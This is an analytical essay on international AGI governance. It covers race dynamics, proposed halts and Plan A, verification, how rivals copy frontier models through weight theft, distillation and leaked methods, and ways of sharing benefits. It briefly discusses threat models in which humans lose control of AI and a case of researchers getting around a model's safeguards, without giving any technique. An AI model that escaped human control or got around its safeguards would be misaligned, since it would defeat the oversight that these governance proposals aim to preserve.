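Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their case by starting with the payoffs a supporter of racing might assume and correcting them step by step. They warn that only the order of the payoffs matters.

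| Payoff to one state | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Even after counting the dangers of a race, a country is still tempted to race alone, because the payoff is 4, against 3 for cooperating. Doubt about domination lowers the payoff from racing alone to 3, since a small lead might not be enough to dominate anyone and a large one would be hard to keep when rivals can steal the weights. But the benefits of cooperation would have been enough on their own to remove the temptation, because they raise the payoff from cooperating to 5. The conclusion therefore depends less on how terrible a race would be than on how much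 the rivals could gain by working together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, including Dung, 2026) also argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the important question of whether a state should race if its rival is certain to. They do so because they think no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to. In 2025 they saw no real race to AGI because governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers moved freely between countries, and companies published the weights of many leading models. That was a fair reading, but it is harder to defend now that Washington has cut off foreign users' access to the best models and Clayton has said that the risk of not being first is high.

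It is also unclear whether an Apollo-style project would count as racing. They define a state as racing if it acts mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. A leading nation that really would stop for three months to test a dangerous system does not fit this definition. But it would first need a lead, and its rivals could not easily tell whether it was racing.

### An agreement to halt

A state that wants neither to race nor to lose needs an agreement that binds everyone. The most detailed draft comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt, which might last for decades.

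The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the same limit as the MAGIC proposal, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Companies could keep using the models they already have. Governments would track down existing chips, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

At ordinary efficiency, 16 such chips would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year, so after three years the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, although they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills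 to do this research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might learn secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they think even a 10% chance of human extinction is intolerable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1%, or who expects safety research to succeed within a few years, could reasonably reject the proposal.

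Supporters of the halt do not rule out superintelligence forever. One possible condition for ending the halt is a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor. A joint project might therefore follow the halt, but no single nation would build superintelligence first.

### Keeping several countries level

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. The group became famous for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Its *AI 2040* (2026) describes what the group thinks governments should do instead. Under "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

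*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) sets out the plan's main rules. Countries would stop AI systems from rapidly improving AI. They would publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, while keeping customers' conversations private. Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of ability, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. In the mid-2030s they would all pause, with systems better than the top human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment for as long as it took.

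Kokotajlo's position is almost the reverse of the Apollo scenario. Kokotajlo wants to create time for caution by agreement and regards a leading nation's advantage as a danger. On this view, other countries' ability to copy the leader is useful because it stops a few chief executives or one president from controlling all the most capable AI.

Kokotajlo's team prefers Plan A to a complete halt. *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, quotes them as saying that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so into another dangerous race. With far more chips in the world by then, that race would go faster. Plan A tries to prevent such a race by letting each side disable or destroy data centres that the other built after the deal. The United States might put its new data centres in Mongolia and China might put its own in Canada, where an attack would be less likely to start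 a world war.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the bargain has no real procedure for making decisions, and that either country could cripple the other's economy by destroying its computers, perhaps for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The bargain also limits how many chips and robots each country can have. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects these limits to be the hardest part to negotiate, because there is no obvious way to divide the chips and robots fairly.

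### Could anyone verify it?

Supporters of a state project say that a halt or slowdown is worth little if a rival can cheat. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The remaining 1% still matters, because if the world has 15 million H100 equivalents, 1% is 150,000, more than xAI's large cluster had when it opened in 2024. But many of these chips are presumably scattered in small groups, and a government would have to gather them secretly.

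A secret project would also have far fewer chips than the open ones, although it could read everything they published. AI Futures Project estimates that the secret project would have less than a 10% chance of winning and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the group's blog replied that China might cheat anyway, because it could want to slow the United States down for its own sake. Kokotajlo responds to such worries by arguing that Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American progress, so slowing the United States also slows China.

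These figures suggest that inspectors could catch a large violation in the next few years but would have more trouble if better methods let small clusters do the work of large ones. Scher and colleagues accept this, so they want to act soon and restrict research as well as chips.

### A peaceful leader and the likely alternative

Supporters of a state project can accept many of these criticisms and still point out that nobody has signed an agreement. Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at 5–20%. Scher and colleagues say the political will for a halt does not yet exist, and they estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Without an agreement, the likely alternative is a race between companies, and Kokotajlo thinks people are then more likely than not to lose control of AI. A careful government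 with a real lead might do better than companies in a race.

A state project would have to be noticeably safer than waiting for Plan A, because nobody can estimate the risk of catastrophe to within a few points. Suppose, for illustration, that this risk is 50% if the companies keep racing and 15% under Plan A, which is Kokotajlo's own rough figure. If Plan A has a 12% chance of adoption, the overall risk of waiting for it is about 46%. A state project would then be the better choice if its risk were 40%, but not if it were 48%.

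The comparison may also be wrong to assume that starting a state project would end any hope of an agreement. A state project might make one easier, because a government that ran its country's only frontier project could stop it with a single order. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that private ownership could survive such an agreement, since a government frightened enough to bargain with China over superintelligence would be unlikely to leave its development to companies.

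But the project would have to offer to stop before it had a commanding lead. China would have little reason to believe that a government would give up an advantage it had just spent $100 billion a year to gain. If Katzke and Futerman are right, China might already be planning an attack.

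## Could other states copy the first AI?

A state that feared the leading nation's project could try to get much the same AI for itself instead of attacking the project. It might steal the weights, train its own model on the answers of the leader's AI, learn the leader's methods from researchers and papers, or work them out independently once it knew that AGI was possible. Most copiers would combine several of these, and outsiders often cannot tell afterwards which one mattered most.

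### Stealing the weights

Theft gives the copier the most for the least work. The American research organisation RAND (2024) singled out the weights as most worth guarding, because they contain the result of all the chips, data and methods used in training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Someone who steals the weights then needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run it. The architecture is the plan of how the model's parts fit together, and the thief may be able to infer it from the weights. The compute cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024 (a token is a word or part of a word).

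A state that already had suitable data centres could probably get a stolen model running within days or weeks, and the leader could not take it back. But the thief would lack the staff, data and methods to make the next model. The stolen model would also have any dangerous faults that the leader had not yet found.

A model's weights are easier to guard than most secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so they are harder to remove unnoticed than a design an engineer can memorise, and most staff can use the model without having access to the weights. Even so, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

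A RAND study sorted defences into five security levels, each matched to a kind of attacker. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. An AGI project would need Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 draft of the requirements for that level, describes it as security that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

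No leading developer is known to have claimed Level 5, and the standard is only in its first version. Developers say little about their defences, partly because the details would help thieves. Anthropic was fairly specific in 2025, when it tightened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. Under its policy, the defences were meant to stop criminals and corporate spies, but not state programmes that specifically targeted the company.

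The best recent evidence is an outside judgement by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), who extended RAND's security levels from model weights to research methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They thought that most frontier developers might already meet the two lowest levels, and that a normal company could probably reach Level 3. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, which companies might not manage without government help. A state project would have that help from the start, but it would also be a more tempting target.

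### Training on the leader's answers

Distillation requires no break-in. The copier sends the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Doing it to a competitor usually breaks the competitor's terms of service, but it is much less clear whether it breaks the law.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's claim is fairly strong because the company can see its own records, but outsiders cannot check them. Both American companies would also gain from restrictions on their Chinese rivals.

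Sixteen million exchanges would be cheap to add to a model's training but could not replace the rest of it. If each exchange supplied 1,500 tokens, the total would be 24 billion tokens, which would cost $600,000 at $25 per million. Those tokens would amount to less than 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. The copier must first build a strong model with its own chips and data. Distillation can then teach that model to reason, write code and use tools more like the leader's model.

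A disputed case from June 2026 suggests how fast copying might work and how much it might miss. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, less than eight weeks after GPT-5.5 came out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the software company Graphistry had suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and nobody has proved the claim.

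If Graphistry was right, GLM-5.2 acquired only part of its teachers' ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked all three models to rewrite software tools in a different programming language, in an unpublished test. GLM-5.2's versions passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8 and 78% for GPT-5.5, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The three models scored nearly the same on well-known public tests of science and mathematics, so such tests may make a distilled model look closer to the original than it is.

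The leading nation could largely prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but then other countries could not use the model either.

### Methods that leave with people

Stealing a method can help a copier for longer than stealing a model, because the method can improve every model the copier trains afterwards, while a stolen model is useful only until something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training steers it towards the ones they prefer. A rival that had learned the technique before its publication would have gained no new model to run, but it could have made each of its later models much more useful.

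Methods are also harder to guard than weights. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others are simple enough to leak in a short conversation. One example is the main idea behind the transformer, the design of nearly all of today's language models. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted saw a serious risk that attackers of every kind, including the least skilled, would exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk and insiders who can be recruited.

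A state that copied the leader's methods would still need chips, data and engineers, and some months to experiment and train. A shortage of chips alone could leave it well behind. Better methods cut the compute needed by about two-thirds each year, and the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so the leader's effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. If ability depends mainly on effective compute, a state with all the leader's methods but a tenth of its compute would be about ten months behind.

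Analysts have estimated that DeepSeek, often cited as proof that good methods can replace money, spent well over $500 million on hardware. The $5.6 million it reported spending on V3 covers the final training run but not earlier research and experiments.

Methods also lose their value as others discover them or find better ones. Some give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years, so a method that takes a spy a year to deliver may already be widely known by then.

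### Rediscovery and the Soviet bomb

Even a state that obtained no secrets would learn from the leading nation's announcement that AGI was achievable, and could then put far more money into building it. The finished product might also reveal the general approach. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and hid most of that reasoning from users. Four months later DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its own method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models as an idea that outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. R1 is an imperfect example, however, because OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

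The Soviet atomic bomb is the most famous case of a state copying a rival's decisive weapon. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies, including Klaus Fuchs, had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. The US government had also published a general account of the Manhattan Project within days of bombing Hiroshima. Even with this help, the Soviet Union took four years from the start of its crash programme in August 1945, slightly longer than the Americans, who had needed a little over three and a half years from the start of their full-scale effort.

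Historians usually credit espionage with saving the Soviet Union one or two years. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. The stolen design helped Soviet scientists avoid mistakes and check their results, but they still needed uranium, which was very scarce in the Soviet Union in 1945, and the reactors and chemical plants to turn it into plutonium. Britain's experience supports this explanation. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, yet Britain did not test its own until October 1952.

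The United States also overestimated its lead. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. An AGI project could likewise overestimate its lead and plan too long a safety pause.

A state that learns only the leader's methods would still need chips and power stations, just as the Soviet Union still needed uranium and reactors after it learned how the bomb worked. If the state has to build them, copying will take years. A state such as China, which already has many chips and good models of its own, would need much less time. Stolen weights are different because they are the working model itself, and can be duplicated at almost no cost. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union only a description of a bomb, which its factories then had to build.

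### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the best measure of how quickly followers catch up, because anyone can download and test them. Chinese companies make most of the leading ones. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on its index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

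Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts them four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The harder test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months before it, which was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out.

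| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | Best available since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI's cyber assessment | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

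The two institutions disagree about whether the gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI estimated it at about three months. AISI found that the gap on hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Part of the difference may be noise, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for a single model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, runs from 148 to 159 points, which is wider than the gap between open and closed models. AISI also warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

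The followers have made progress in practical work as well as on tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that two newer Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich.

It is much harder to say how the followers did it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, just below the 150 that GPT-5 had reached the previous August. Epoch AI estimates that K2.5 used about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. At the usual rate of improvement, better methods would have saved less than half the compute in those five months. Distillation and training aimed at the tests might each explain some of the remaining difference. The estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative, might also be wrong.

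These lags may not apply to an AGI project. They compare release dates, so they miss any model that a leader keeps private. If the leading nation used its best model internally for three months longer before release than its rivals used theirs, a four-month gap between releases would mean the rivals were seven months behind. Today's followers can also query the leaders' models, read published papers and hire people from competing companies. A single national project that sold and published little would probably be harder to follow, unless a rival stole its weights.

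### What a copy four months behind could do

A few months matter because AI is improving quickly. Suppose the leader's AI can usually complete tasks that would take a skilled person 16 hours, and that this length doubles every four months, roughly the recent pace. Suppose also that the leader has enough chips to run a million copies of its AI at once, and that a rival has a tenth as many chips.

| Who has the AI | Task length it can handle | Instances it can run |
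|---|---|---|
| The leading nation | 16 hours | 1,000,000 |
| A rival that has just stolen the weights | 16 hours | 100,000 |
| A rival whose own model is four months behind | 8 hours | 100,000 |

The rival with its own model could do most of the eight-hour jobs the leader could, but only a tenth as many at once. It would fail more often at 16-hour jobs, or have to divide them into parts. A thief would start with the same ability as the leader, but if it made no improvements, after a year the leader's AI would handle tasks eight times as long as the thief's could.

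How much these differences matter depends on the purpose. A hundred thousand instances might be plenty for a few serious cyberattacks, but they would not match a million at running factories or searching for new drugs. The copy might therefore give a state most of the leader's power to do harm but much less of its power to make people richer.

The same lead would matter more if AI sped up AI research. Suppose the leader's AI made research five times as fast once it could handle 16-hour tasks. The length of task it could handle would then double about every 24 days. After four months and five doublings, it could handle tasks of 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. A rival just reaching 16 hours at that point would be behind by a factor of 32, rather than two at the old pace. The rival's research would then speed up too, but probably by less, because it would have a tenth as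 many AI researchers.

The fivefold speed-up is only an illustration, and a shortage of chips for experiments might keep the real figure much lower. But if the speed-up were large, theft would also be more valuable. A state that stole an AI capable of doing research could use it to do the work of many of the researchers it lacked, and could start to catch up without stealing again.

### Building instead of copying

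Middle powers could save a lot of money by following the leader, but Abecassis and colleagues give four reasons why copying is a poor substitute for building. First, many open-weight models have licences that limit their use. Meta's Llama licence, for instance, prohibits most military uses. Second, governments may end the supply of good open-weight models. Third, the high fixed cost of training favours a few large suppliers, whose lead may keep growing. Fourth, a permanent follower has other disadvantages. The leader's profits fund its next model, while the follower's whole economy works with weaker tools and its government must keep subsidising the effort to stay close.

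The argument about licences is the weakest of the four. A state willing to steal weights is unlikely to respect a licence, and a law-abiding state can choose a model with fewer restrictions. For example, Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as unrestricted.

Recent prices are also evidence against the idea that the leaders' advantage must keep growing. In AISI's simulated network attack, a full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which got equally far. Followers can evidently compete on price while a few months behind, but they may be selling at a loss, and low prices do not guarantee that they can pay for the next, larger training run.

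The most convincing objection to copying is that the copier always stays behind the leader, which is a greater disadvantage if AI speeds up research. A copier also depends on the leader's choices. It gets only the abilities and languages the leader chose to develop, along with any faults, and it gets nothing new if the leader improves its security. This matters less to a country that mainly wants cheap software than to one that wants to defend itself against the leader.

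### Would an open project leak more?

An Apollo-style project would be open about its existence, aims and at least some of its results, and might hire from many countries. Bostrom doubts that a fully international project could keep its secrets, partly because some of its staff might have diplomatic protection. These staff might pass on methods or models before the models were safe to release. He thinks this would be difficult to prevent even in a project limited to allied countries.

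This is a serious worry, but the number of people with access may matter more than their nationality. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leaking something important. With 300 such people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 26%. If foreign recruitment doubled each person's risk, the chance of a leak would rise to 45%. If the project instead gave access to 3,000 people at the original risk, the chance would be 95%. A project could therefore hire from many countries and still be safer than a purely national one that gave access to far more people.

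Past projects don't clearly show whether openness makes copying easier. The United States hid the Manhattan Project's purpose even from most of its workers, but Soviet spies still obtained the bomb's design. It announced Apollo's goal and published a great deal about its progress, yet the Soviet Union never landed anyone on the Moon. The giant Soviet N1 rocket failed on all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet programme had problems with engines, money and organisation that American openness could do little to solve. An AI project might be easier to copy, because copying a model takes far less industry than copying a rocket.

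Secrecy would mainly help protect the project's methods. A secret project would publish no papers and sell no access to its model, so rivals would have little to read or distil. It could also tell each researcher only what they needed to know, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the most important protection for methods. But researchers who cannot talk to each other work more slowly, and the project might lose more of its lead by slowing down than it would through leaks.

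Secrecy would do less to protect the weights. Rivals would probably notice data centres on that scale whether or not the government announced them, and after that, guards, locks and vetting would matter more than secrecy. An open project could publish its aims, budget and safety results while giving only a few hundred people access to the weights. Its methods would be harder to contain, because many more researchers would need them every day and some of them would eventually change jobs.

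## What the leading nation could share safely

A leading nation that kept its model weights secret could still share a great deal, from the medicines its AI discovered to the chips the AI ran on. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the subject, and comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. It distinguishes between sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as chips, data and know-how. The table below divides these further and adds finished discoveries. It lists the benefits roughly in order of how much power they give the recipient, starting with the least.

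| Benefit | What the recipient gains | Can the leader take it back? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished discoveries | Medicines, better crops, repaired software | No | A few have harmful uses |
| Money or equity | Cash to spend on anything | Only future payments | Officials may steal it or buy weapons |
| Supervised access | Use of the AI on the leader's terms | Yes, within hours | Users may get around the safeguards |
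| Chips | The means to run and train models | Rented ones, but not delivered ones | The recipient may train a dangerous model or run a stolen one |
| Safety knowledge | Better tests and safeguards | No | Some of it also makes AI more capable |
| Weights | The AI itself | No | Anyone who has them can remove the safeguards |

If the leading nation can withdraw a benefit, it can stop a recipient from misusing that benefit, but the recipient then has less reason to rely on it. Dennis and colleagues warn of the same dependency that worries the middle powers.

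They also consider whether sharing needs a policy at all, because markets already spread AI widely. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and the price of using the leading models has fallen steadily. That happened because companies were competing for customers. A state project that replaced those companies would be under much less pressure to sell cheaply, or at all.

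### Finished discoveries

If the project's AI designed a malaria vaccine, the leading nation could publish the recipe, and other countries would gain the vaccine without the ability to design the next one. Google DeepMind did something similar in 2022, when it published its AI's predictions of the structures of about 200 million proteins for anyone to use.

Under this arrangement the leader chooses the questions. A rich country's AI might work on heart disease long before it worked on sleeping sickness. Dennis and colleagues suggest directing research towards poor countries' needs with prizes and with promises to buy useful products that don't exist yet. The project could also set aside part of its computing for other countries' questions. If it could run a million copies of its AI, 1% would be 10,000 AI researchers. The leader could check every answer before releasing it. The recipients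 would still need factories to make a vaccine from its recipe and clinics to give it to people.

Some discoveries are dangerous for a time, so the leader would have to share them privately first and publish them later. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that they could repair their systems before criminals had a similar model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. When a company repairs its software, everyone who uses it is safer, including people in countries with no access to the model. But until the flaws are repaired, criminals could use a list of them to plan attacks, and checking and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

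### The Windfall Clause

Money is the most flexible benefit, and Dennis and colleagues think recipients may value it more than goods or services of the same cost. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes the best-known scheme for sharing AI profits. AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits before they had any prospect of earning them. The rate would rise with profits, as in an income tax, but the brackets would depend on the size of the world economy. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

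| Profit as a share of world output | Part of that slice given away | Amount in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 (profits too low) |

The company would owe $488 billion, a little under 10% of its profit. But it would owe far less at lower profits. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company with $1 trillion of profit would still be in the 1% bracket and would give away about $9 billion, or roughly a dollar for every person on Earth. AI could make one country extremely rich before the clause paid out much to anyone else.

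O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign early because the promise costs little while huge profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The promise would cost a company more as it got closer to AGI, and the company would be harder to persuade.

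Some critics would tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority, and that the clause could send money abroad, which taxes rarely do. But in an Apollo-style project the state might already own the profits, so a political majority would have to agree to give some of them to foreigners. The record of foreign aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. The United States did not, and at its economy's current size it would have to give about $210 billion a year to do so.

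### Six dollars for each Indian

MacAskill's joint project would give countries part ownership instead of a donation. In his Forethought note, he proposes reserving 10% of the equity for countries in good standing, meaning those that train no frontier models without permission and do not attack the project's members. Half of the reserve would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

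Suppose the project earns $1 trillion a year and pays all of it out, and 190 countries with 8.2 billion people qualify. The reserve would receive $100 billion. Half of that, split equally among the countries, would give each one $263 million. The other half, split by population, would give them about $6.10 per person.

| Yearly payment per person | Country of 1 million people | India (1.46 billion people) |
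|---|---|---|
| From the half split by country | $263 | $0.18 |
| From the half split by population | $6.10 | $6.10 |
| Total | $269 | $6.28 |

Someone in the small country would receive about 43 times as much as someone in India. In Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, each person would receive roughly $26,000. A politician could truthfully call the scheme broad because every government would have a share, but most people live in large countries and would each receive about the price of a cheap lunch.

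If the whole reserve were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $12. If it went only to the nearly 700 million people whom Dennis and colleagues count as extremely poor, each would receive about $143, or two months' income for someone living on $2.15 a day.

The formula looks no better as a way to pay countries not to build AGI. It would give money to countries like Tuvalu that were never going to build it. India might, but its government would get about $9 billion a year for holding back, less than half the projected cost of a single leading AI cluster in 2028. The project might also pay nothing for years if it put its profits into larger training runs.

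One advantage of equity over a fixed sum is that its value rises with the success of AI. Dennis and colleagues describe a public fund that would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The fund would pay most when AI was most profitable, which is probably also when AI would be putting the most people out of work.

### Supervised access and its limits

More than a billion people already use AI models that run on a company's own computers. The company can refuse dangerous requests, keep records and close accounts. A leading nation could offer its AGI in the same way. MacAskill proposes giving countries in good standing cheap access to a restricted version.

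Access is worth little to people who cannot afford it or get online. Dennis and colleagues report that in January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. About a third of the world's people had no reliable internet connection. The leading nation could charge poor countries less, but customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price.

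Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Cisco and Microsoft. Britain's AI Security Institute also had early access, and Anthropic promised British banks access, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic to extend Project Glasswing access to UK banks*.

On 2 June 2026 Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It did not name them, but TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list of 14 countries: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The new partners reportedly included Samsung and NATO (9to5Mac, 2026). Japan's finance minister said her government and several Japanese financial institutions had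 access, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Canada's government received access through its national cybersecurity agency, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*.

India is the only country on the list that is not rich, and no African or Latin American countries are included. Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and most of those are in rich countries. That is a sensible way to protect the most people quickly, but it also means that the first foreign organisations to receive a powerful model were mainly in countries friendly to America. A state project would probably be at least as selective.

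Ten days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Mythos 5 was the newer version of the restricted model, and Fable 5 was the same model with stronger safeguards for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect the same day. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans too. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

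The government acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. Anthropic replied that the flaws the method exposed were minor and that other public models could find them. Anthropic may well have been right, but foreign users had no part in the dispute.

The US government restored access in stages. On 27 June it let selected American organisations that run critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In early July Anthropic was still working to give Mythos 5 to more partners and hoped to include some foreign ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US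 order* that the American companies Cisco and Dragos had kept the older preview version during the ban, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency was cut off.

The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but France's research minister still complained of a "kill switch" that threatened work in mathematics and science, as IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reported. A hospital or power company that depended on the model could have suffered much more. The leading nation could reduce this danger by promising to keep an older, safer model running whenever it withdrew the newest one. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June.

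Supervision also takes away some of the recipient's privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A defence ministry would hesitate to let a foreign company hold a month of its questions, and would hesitate more if a foreign government ran the AI.

### Chips and the bargain they make possible

The leading nation could lend other countries computing power over the internet or deliver chips to them. It could end a loan at any time and check roughly what the borrower was doing. A country with its own chips could run models without anyone watching and train new ones for its own languages, farms and hospitals. The leader could not recover chips it had delivered, but it could refuse to supply more, and the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that the delivered ones would soon be a much smaller part of the total.

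The main danger of donating chips is that they are useful for almost any kind of AI. A country that had stolen the leader's weights but had nowhere to run them could run them in a donated data centre. Designers might build chips that report or limit their own use, but Dennis and colleagues think this needs much more research, and the recipients might see such chips as a way for foreigners to spy on their data centres.

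Many countries would also need engineers and electricity before they could use the chips. In 2022, only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest paying for training and local research jobs as well, although nobody can take back knowledge once it is shared.

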